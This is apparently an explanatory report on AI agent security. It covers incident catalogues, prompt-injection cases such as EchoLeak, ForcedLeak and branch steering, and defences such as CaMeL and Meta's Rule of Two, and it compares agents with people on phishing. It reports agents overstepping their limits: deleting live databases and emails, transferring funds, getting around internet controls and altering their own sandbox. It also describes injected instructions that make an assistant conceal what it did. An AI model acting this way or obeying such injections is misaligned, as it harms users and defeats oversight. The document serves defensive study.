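| Real-world harm | 72 | 62 | 2 |

The remaining incidents come from AI companies' own tests and from reports on attack campaigns. Most of the real harm came from agents doing ordinary work. An assistant deleted more than 200 emails after losing the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them, and another agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a digital wallet. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 cases), and being able to take a serious step without a check (21 cases).

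Wang and colleagues tested these explanations by rebuilding 96 of the incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, an agent had to fix a bug, and the software's tests erased and recreated a table in the live database. A second version was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed live records in about half of the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second.

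Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the suspected hazard and in at most 1 percent of runs without it. The surroundings matter, but so does the model, because most runs with the hazard ended without harm. Accidents too can therefore have causes in both, as when an agent runs tests without checking what they do and someone has connected those tests to the live database.

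The study is less useful for testing Schneier's prediction. It includes only incidents in which the agent chose a harmful action, which excludes attacks like the one on LiteLLM. AI models also did most of the classifying. One author checked 30 classifications and agreed with all of them, but when another model reclassified the 72 real-world incidents, it chose the same root cause in only 55.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a broader catalogue of 487 public records from 2022 to September 2026. It also shows a gap between demonstrations and harm. Only five of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or from flaws reported to vendors involved harm to a real party, compared with 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and accidents.

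But attackers appear much more often in this registry. Among harmful incidents in which a generative AI system acted, it contains 44 real attacks and 34 accidents without an attacker, while Wang and colleagues found an attacker in 10 of their 72 cases. Part of the difference is probably because the registry covers more years, includes cases in which someone deliberately misused an agent, and counts the automatic loading of a web resource as an action. Together, the catalogues show that demonstrated attacks are a poor guide to recorded harm, but they do not establish whether attackers or accidents cause more of it.

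Neither catalogue can show how often a typical agent causes harm, because neither counts the agents that worked safely. The registry's figures also depend on who publishes reports. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised the share of records with real harm from 24 to 40 percent.

### How far to trust companies' figures

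Many of the available figures come from companies with something to sell. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites a survey in which 88 percent of organisations reported an AI agent security incident in the previous year, but that figure includes suspected incidents. The same paper repeats a claim that people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM packages about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM has a reason to play down the incident, but if the three-hour figure is wrong, the download count is hard to rely on too.

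The people who find flaws have a commercial interest too. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak, had recently raised $100 million for its agent-security platform. The registry's creators disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. But Salesforce and Microsoft confirmed the flaws in their products by fixing them, and those flaws are better established than estimates of how many companies were at risk.

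Severity scores describe the harm an attacker could do, not whether anyone has done it. Microsoft, the vendor, gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

### Why demonstrations outnumber known losses

Part of the gap exists because responsible disclosure is meant to prevent losses. Researchers report a flaw privately, the vendor repairs it, and the public hears about it afterwards. Vendors can often repair online AI services quickly, since a change on their own servers protects every customer at once. But Lisichkin's team reported the Cursor flaw in August 2025, and Cursor didn't release the fix until January 2026.

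Some attacks also fail easily when the model or the product around it changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 43 cases in which untrusted text misled an agent. The five models they tested caused harm in between 0 and 28 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. In 13 cases involving malicious or altered tools and packages, the range was 49 to 73 percent. The researchers could reproduce eight incidents, including ForcedLeak, only after restoring a detail of the original product, in some cases an interface that loaded images automatically. But these were old attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a newer model would probably do better.

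Most injections found in the wild are crude. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one per 78,000 addresses, and a study that found them in about 1 percent of real CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that the injections in its CVs were all readable, handwritten text, and that none were the computer-optimised attacks common in research. In Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google describes most of the web injections it found as experiments or pranks. This may change, as malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

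Low use of agents could explain why attackers have shown so little interest in them. The Indian Express cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that fewer than 5 percent of companies' applications used agents for specific tasks in 2025 and that more than 40 percent would in 2026. If low use were the main limit, attacks should have grown rapidly too. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Most of the incidents with an attacker were researchers' demonstrations, so the comparison is rough, but low use seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

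Attackers may have easier ways to make money, such as phishing and ransomware, as Anthropic argued. The attack on LiteLLM stole credentials directly, without having to persuade a model to hand them over. Criminals can also use agents as tools instead of targets. Salesforce describes a ransomware attack, named JadePuffer by the security company Sysdig, in which a person started the operation and an AI agent carried out the technical intrusion. The agent got in by exploiting Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The attack is consistent with Schneier's prediction, even though both the attacker's tool and the victim's software involved AI.

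Some thefts may have gone unnoticed. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data went out from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. In EchoLeak, the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the user would have seen at most a broken image. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a flaw that leaves clear traces.

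Of the 72 cases of real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 32 involved lost data and only 10 involved disclosed data. This may be partly because people notice a missing database sooner than a copied file. But poor detection cannot easily explain the shortage of destructive attacks or fraudulent payments, because victims would notice those. Wang and colleagues found only two cases of real-world harm from prompt injection. They would probably have found more if criminals were often using it to delete files or move money, even if many victims kept quiet.

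## Can a system be secure if its model is not?

When researchers broke commercial assistants, vendors often stopped the attack by changing the software around the model, while the model itself remained as easy to deceive as before. The main reply to the claim of inherent insecurity is to make this a design principle, so that developers assume an attacker can make the model output anything and have ordinary code decide which outputs take effect. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a carefully designed system may withstand prompt injection even if its model cannot.

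### Least privilege, sandboxes and approval

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. If the toy mail assistant only has to summarise messages, its owner can let it read the mailbox but not send or delete anything. An injection could still corrupt the summary, but the mail server would refuse a command to delete the mailbox. David C recommends a stricter version, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A stranger has no right to search the user's mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to search it either. The drawback is that the assistant can't look up the answer to a stranger's reasonable question.

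Passwords and access tokens are too coarse to limit an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there.

A sandbox can also limit the damage from a prompt injection. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, notes that the same injection may do far less harm through a tightly sandboxed agent than through one that can reach files and stored passwords. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts.

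These controls fail if the agent can change them. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, told Infosecurity Magazine that in some attacks the agent's output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox. In others, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it contained the commands the attack needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. So the agent must not be able to change the code that enforces the rules, and that code must have no flaws the agent can exploit.

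The last standard control is a person who approves important actions. That person can stop an attack that every other control has missed, if they notice it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a simple test, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
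- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than the trifecta's, which covers only sending data out, because changing state also includes actions such as deleting a file or booking a hotel. Meta gives examples of how a designer might limit each property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and payment. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so it uses a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's live systems, so engineers filter what it reads according to who wrote it.

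Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an injection could make an agent that maintains a shop's website post false prices. A designer could reply that the website is a sensitive system, but then the rule would forbid most agents that act on outside text. An agent without the third property, which only reads and reports, can still give its user a false summary. Fogel said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties, and called the rule a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection and as a supplement to least privilege.

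### Six designs and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developer did not foresee |
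| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing the plan in response to what it finds; an attacker can still alter the content of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | Tasks that don't split up this way; a document can still get a wrong answer about itself |
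| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside data | The planning model cannot react to the data; the extracted values may be false |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which can call tools and the reading model | The same, although a program can allow for more situations |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Any detail of the request that the reply needs |

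The recruiter's assistant could use map-reduce. A separate copy of the model would read each CV and return only a score from 1 to 10, and ordinary code would rank the scores. A line hidden in a CV could raise that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower a rival's or make the assistant send an email. However, the recruiter could no longer ask the assistant to compare two candidates' careers in its own words.

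Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately accept such losses. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work securely.

### One request through CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the code-then-execute design into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three main parts. A privileged model plans, a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools, and an interpreter (the software that runs the plan) makes every tool call.

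Suppose a user types "Send the report to the address in Bob's note". The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, simplified here:

```
note = read_note("Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", note)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(address, report)
```

The interpreter then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the note and records where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the note.
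2. It gives the note to the reading model, which has to return an email address. The interpreter records that this address came from the note.
3. It fetches the report and records that only the company's employees may read it.
4. Before sending anything, it runs the policy for sending email. A policy is a small piece of code that receives the proposed action and the records attached to each value, and either allows or refuses the action. Suppose this policy lets a file go only to people who may read it. Bob is an employee, so the email goes out.

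Suppose an attacker adds a line to Bob's note telling the assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address. The planning model has already written the program and never reads the line. The reading model may obey it, but can only return an address. No step in the program uses the payroll file, so the attack fails however persuasive the line is. This protection also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as a parameterised query does.

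The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with another one. The program doesn't change and the reading model works correctly, but the address is false, so only the policy can stop the report from reaching the attacker. It will block the email if the attacker is an outsider, because the report is for employees, but not if the attacker is an employee who is allowed to read it, even though the user didn't mean to send it to them. If Bob has left to work for a customer, the policy will also block the email the user wanted to send.

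CaMeL is therefore designed to guarantee that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan and that no tool call breaks the policies. It doesn't guarantee that any value is true, so a false sales figure in Bob's note would appear in a summary of the note.

CaMeL's guarantees also depend on several assumptions. One is that the user's request can be trusted, but users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this assumption as one of three gaps, along with manipulated outputs and side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape.

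The interpreter also has to track every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes cases in which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the customer's secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the mark doesn't change, so the interpreter doesn't record that the mark depends on the balance. A later step can then send an email only if the mark is still there, which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues avoided this class of error in their own interpreter by proving its tracking sound in the proof-checking language Lean. Programmers could repair CaMeL's interpreter too, since the flaw is in classical software.

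### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents protected by CaMeL with undefended ones. The researchers adapted AgentDojo, the test with simulated email and banking, so that a central agent delegates work to specialised ones, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without a defence, and 0.2 percent with CaMeL protecting each agent. The largest drop was for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 percent.

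On a second benchmark, consisting of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

This looks like a poor trade-off for those two models, since without any defence, attacks succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the benchmark used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist stronger ones. A model's trained resistance may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. CaMeL's control over the plan doesn't depend on how an injection is worded, but a test with fixed attacks doesn't measure this advantage.

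Those tests used CaMeL without any policies, so they measured only the drawbacks of planning in advance. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without policies, and also tested Randori, their own alternative. The table shows how often each agent completed its tasks when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
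| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, policies on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Policies reduced CaMeL's usefulness by nearly half, and on this benchmark they stopped few additional attacks. Without policies, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs on GPT-5.2 and four in 382 on MiMo-v2.5, while none succeeded with policies on. Planning in advance had already blocked most of the attacks, because about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack required a tool call that the user's task would never include.

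Randori loses less for two reasons. It first tests its program in a simulated bank, so it can correct mistakes before the program runs on real data. The planning model can also "endorse" certain untrusted values in advance, which lets the program use them in sensitive actions. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, for example, the plan can endorse the payment details in that file. Without endorsement, Randori's score on MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6 to 54.2 percent. With only 16 tasks, differences of this size are uncertain, but CaMeL's fall to 37.5 percent on both models is harder to attribute to chance.

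Endorsement also has a drawback, because it can let an attack through. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of Randori. In both, the task was to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. When Randori couldn't endorse anything, it blocked this attack but also couldn't pay an honest bill from a file.

A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent hardly does anything. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL resisted an attack without completing the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped, often after returning some retrieved text. These runs all used one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Part of the problem was that the planning model had to write one complete, valid program, so a model that writes better programs should complete more tasks.

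*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a defence that doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance. A gateway withholds sensitive data from the model and gives it a reference number and a short summary instead. When the model issues a request to send invoice 42 to an approver, for example, a rule engine checks the complete request, and a separate program sends the invoice only if nothing has changed since the check. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the defence cut the attack success rate from 31.5 to 0.6 percent. It also cut the share of tasks completed without attacks from 70.1 to 60.8 percent. When attacks were present, however, the defended agent completed 56.6 percent of its users' tasks, compared with 47.2 percent for the undefended agent. An agent that obeys an attacker often fails its user as well, so a comparison without attacks overstates the defence's drawbacks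 in a hostile setting.

### Teams of agents and agents that use a screen

A team of agents can be insecure even when every agent in it is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The first agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection. The central agent put the resulting summary in a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated the whole message, including the untrusted summary, as a trusted request from its user. Its planning model therefore read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

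The researchers fixed this by splitting messages between agents into instructions, which the next planning model reads, and data, which it can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. After this change, no attack succeeded in their tests. The share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

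Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if, say, a cookie notice appeared. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of alternatives the agent never used.

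Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks of this kind without isolation. With isolation, the agent solved 28.4 percent of them at the first attempt and 56.9 percent within five. The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57 percent of performance is based on the second figure, which assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Both figures make the loss look slightly larger than it is, because an undefended agent would probably also fail some of these tasks if it tried them again.

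Isolation also left agents open to a new kind of attack. An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan can still influence which of its alternatives the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Under the plan, the agent closes cookie notices, so it clicks on the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but versions of the attack got past both. A policy would be difficult to write here because "click at this position" could mean closing a notice or confirming a purchase.

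Command-line agents have a similar problem. On the INFUSE benchmark, a simplified CaMeL-style check did not clearly reduce successful attacks, although this result applies only to that adaptation. One likely reason is that a single command can serve many purposes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a plan that permits only searching for files and moving them. An injection could still use those two commands to put confidential files on a public drive.

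### "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two"

Raghavan and Schneier argue in their essay on Schneier on Security that an agent can have only two of three qualities, which are being fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent cannot verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent has to check everything slowly, and a fast and secure one has to use a deliberately limited model.

The action selector is fast, and it is immune to injections in outside data because it never reads any, but it can only choose from a list of actions set by its developer. Commercial products also give up some capability for security, though less of it. In July 2026, Willison described an attack in which a malicious website got Claude to reveal its user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to follow. Anthropic fixed the leak by stopping Claude's page-reading tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

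The benchmark figures support a trade-off, but not a strict choice of two out of three. SecureClaw's agent lost about an eighth of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete, an agent under CaMeL's policies lost close to half, and an isolated screen-using agent lost over 70 percent at the first attempt. Slower checking didn't always preserve more ability. Foerster and colleagues also tested Fides, a design that consults the planning model again at every step without showing it the outside data. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and solved 66.7 percent of tasks within five attempts, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many and solved 65.0 percent.

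Security measures also tend to reduce performance less as models improve, because a better planner foresees more situations. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the two strongest models lost less performance under CaMeL than the others did, and in Foerster and colleagues' tests, the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of screen-reading model. If this continues, agents of this type will lose less performance to security as they become more capable, contrary to the claim that danger grows in proportion to capability.

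Better planning cannot recover all of the lost capability, however. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a separate system that enforces similar rules. Its score on 21 workplace-messaging tasks fell from 15 to 8 when its policies were on. TypeGuard's creators observed that many of the tasks require data to flow in ways that no secure policy would allow. An agent that has to follow instructions in a file it cannot verify faces this problem however clever it is. So part of the security does come from giving up capability, mostly the freedom to let outside text decide what the agent does next.

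### Tired approvers and incomplete rules

In many of these designs, a person decides the cases that the rules cannot settle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They also note that even a careful user could miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters, and that checking a draft is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen. The Frontier Model Forum worries that users who click through every request create an "illusion of oversight", but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

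A user's attention might fade because so few approval requests are malicious. If an assistant asks for approval 50 times each working day and encounters one attack a month, only about one request in 1,000 is malicious. CaMeL's approach could reduce the number of requests, because a person can read the whole plan before it starts and the system can then interrupt only when an action would violate a policy.

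That moves the burden to whoever writes the policies. In the example of Bob's note, the policy works only if the company keeps an accurate list of who may read each report. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw can approve an action involving the wrong person or file if a policy is too coarse. Some rules also can't be checked one action at a time. For example, CaMeL has no natural way to express the rule that an agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan against such rules before it runs, and return it to the planning model with an explanation if it fails. Their method has to simplify loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

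Software can help write security policies. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a method for turning an organisation's written policies into verified checks on tool calls. It also describes an earlier system, Progent, in which a model generates and updates the policy for each task. This saves work, but it means that a model writes the rules meant to make its mistakes harmless. *CapLite* (2026) cites researchers who argue that policies written by models are hard to verify, and that defences outside the model have not yet been properly tested against adaptive attacks.

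David C also advises developers to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. Some risk will remain. He would avoid uses where that risk is intolerable, and paying bills from files that outsiders can replace is plausibly one of them. CaMeL's creators say their system is not meant to stop that attack, which was the only one that beat Randori. A company could still have an agent prepare the payment if an employee then confirmed the account number with the supplier by phone. If nobody has time to call, David C would advise keeping the agent away from the payments.

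## Is ordinary software, or a human employee, any safer?

Calling AI systems less secure means comparing them with something. The usual comparison is classical software, but an agent often takes over a person's work, so the person is a fair comparison too. A forged invoice that deceives an AI payment agent might also have deceived the clerk who used to pay the bills, and the accounting software they both rely on also has flaws.

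### Old bugs with known remedies

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. It still occurs 27 years after the security researcher Jeff Forristal documented it in 1998, as Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) points out. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that the security-testing company Synack found critical SQL injection flaws in several industries in 2025, most of all in the technology sector. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software, and three of the published entries are SQL injections. One of them, in the publishing platform Ghost, let people read the database without logging in.

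About two thirds of the ledger's published CVE entries are memory errors, such as buffer overflows. The share is that high partly because many of the projects Anthropic scanned are written in C or C++, which leave most memory checks to the programmer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust do the checks automatically, either before or while the program runs. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, mainly because it wrote new code in memory-safe languages. It left most of the old code alone. However, these languages don't prevent SQL injection or a forgotten password check.

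These bugs persist because the remedies take work and old code stays in use. Ordinary software is therefore often insecure in practice, even though there are known ways to secure it. A company can eliminate SQL injection by rewriting its database queries, but it has no equivalent remedy for prompt injection short of restricting what its agents may read or do.

This advantage applies only to particular kinds of flaw. Nobody has a practical method for removing every flaw from an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that proving the seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years, though the kernel has only about 8,700 lines.

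### What 100,000 flaws can and cannot show

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts exceed the total of about 66,000 that FIRST, an international association of security-response teams, was forecasting in June for the full year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

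Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of these flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) adds that VulnCheck put 1,363 flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities during the year. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because it covers only exploitation that someone has noticed, and flaws published in November have had little time to attract attackers. The team behind Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, refuses to divide exploited flaws by published ones, noting that the number of published flaws grew partly because more organisations gained the right to issue CVE numbers, which did not increase the number of exploited flaws.

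The totals don't show whether classical software is less secure than AI systems, or even whether it has become less secure since 2025. Many of the newly reported flaws had been in the code for years, and people found them in 2026 because they searched harder. The CVE catalogue, like GitHub's advisories, misses much of the weakness of AI systems.

VulnCheck's 1.4 percent is a share of known flaws, so it also cannot be compared with an attack success rate, which is a share of attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 3.2 percent of attempts to inject instructions succeeded. A working method for exploiting a flaw in classical software may succeed against nearly every unpatched machine.

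### How often people fall for phishing

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre sent each of 19,789 employees about one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Employees who clicked the link failed the test.

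The failure rate depended heavily on the email. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

The average failure rate across all the emails was about 12.7 percent. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 65 percent of employees would have done so at least once. The observed figure was lower, which suggests that some people are consistently harder to fool. Similarly, repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against fewer targets than the single-attempt rate would imply.

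Training helped very little. The centre randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and showed those in the training groups a lesson whenever they clicked. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

An earlier field study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that voluntary lessons offered after employees clicked on a phishing email didn't help and may have done harm. In the group that received the lessons, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found better results at 20 companies with more than 1,300 employees in total, where phishing success fell by nearly half within six months alongside repeated tests and mandatory training. But a fall over time is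 weaker evidence than a comparison with untrained colleagues, because later emails may be easier to spot.

### Comparing people with agents

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against the most resistant model to 8.5 percent against the least. Most of the emails in the hospital study succeeded against people more often than that. But an employee failed by clicking a link, while an agent failed only if it took a harmful action and also hid this from its user, which makes the agents look better. Participants in the competition could also read the agent's conversation and write an attack to fit it, while the hospital sent the same few emails to thousands of people. This difference makes the agents look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

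*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of 9 to 20 percent on phishing with failure rates above 97 percent for email agents. But the agents were tested with system prompts optimised to make them fail, and the human studies did not similarly search for the conditions in which people do worst.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that an attacker's effort can change the result completely. The researchers first gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections, and the agents caught every one. They then had a model write new messages and revise its approach based on each agent's responses. These messages made plausible requests, such as a supposed colleague asking for an access token, and contained no commands to ignore earlier instructions.

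Qwen3.7-Plus's susceptibility to the new messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.12 before this revision to 0.95 afterwards. The scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In a test of nine agents, four recognised fewer than 10 percent of the phishing messages and complied with more than 45 percent of the malicious requests. Tan and colleagues scored the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted, without carrying anything out. They did not try the same messages on people, who might also have done badly.

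Two other studies compared people and agents more fairly by giving them the same tasks. Both concern dark patterns, website designs that manipulate visitors, for example by adding an unwanted extra to a shopping basket. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), the designs steered people about a third of the time and agents more than 70 percent of the time. They also worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. In *SusBench* (2025), people and agents resisted the designs about equally well.

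| Study | Failure rate of people | Failure rate of agents | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 1.8–30.8%, depending on the email | Not tested | Clicking a link |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Not tested | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model | Taking a harmful action and hiding it |
| *AgentPhishing* | Not tested | Over 45% for four of nine agents | Complying with a tailored request |
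| *DECEPTICON* | 31.0% and 33.4% on two sets of tasks | Over 70% on both | Giving in to a manipulative design |
| *SusBench* | 32.5% | 31.7% for the best agent | Failing to avoid a manipulative design |

*SusBench* had only 29 human participants, compared with 200 in *DECEPTICON*, and the two studies used different agents and websites. Neither tested theft or fraud. Because their results disagree, it is still unclear whether a typical agent is easier to deceive than a typical person, and the answer probably depends on the agent and the trick.

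### Is prompt injection a kind of scam?

OpenAI compared prompt injection with scams and social engineering in December 2025, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) developed the comparison. Early injections were plain commands, which models often obeyed. As models learned to ignore them, attackers turned to deception. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine email about a company's restructuring and said the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests.

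OpenAI concludes that companies should treat an agent like a customer service worker, who can issue refunds and talks all day to strangers, some of whom lie. The employer expects the worker to be fooled occasionally, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls a human employee would need in the same job. In ChatGPT, for example, a separate check looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to an outside party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

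The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams is misleading. It says scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical fault in the model. Users can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

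The part of this objection about training is weak. Large field studies found that training people to resist phishing achieves little, while training models to resist injections has substantially cut the success rate of standard attacks. The part about responsibility is stronger, because OpenAI designs its agents, chooses what they can access and decides when they are ready to sell, whereas nobody designed human gullibility. OpenAI also leaves part of the work to users by advising them to check confirmation requests carefully.

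The comparison with a human employee fits some attacks better than others. A careful employee might well believe a false email about a restructuring. But few recruiters would approve a candidate because a line in the CV said to forget their instructions, since people know that a CV has no authority over them. A model that follows such a line makes a mistake with no close human equivalent.

### Copies, speed and blame

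Even if an agent and an employee were equally easy to deceive, the consequences would differ. Suppose a phishing email has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of 1,000 employees, independently. It will fool about 100 of them, and some of the others may report it. Now suppose the company uses 1,000 identical assistants that all respond to an email the same way, and one attack in ten fools all of them while the rest fool none. The average is still 100 per attack, but a successful attack fools ten times as many as the phishing email did and leaves no assistant to report it.

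Real assistants differ somewhat, because they see different mailboxes and choose their words partly at random. People share weaknesses too, as the vacation email showed. But companies in different industries may depend on the same model or supplier. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that tampering with a shared component could expose many otherwise independent infrastructure operators at the same time. Uniformity also makes repairs easier, because a developer can update every copy of a model at once, while a hospital has to train its employees one by one.

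In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) asks why delegating work to software should strain security when organisations have always delegated it to people. He answers that organisations delegate to people within an established system of accountability, including contracts, professional licences and liability. An employee who approves a payment can be questioned, disciplined or sued, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the company has assigned responsibility in advance.

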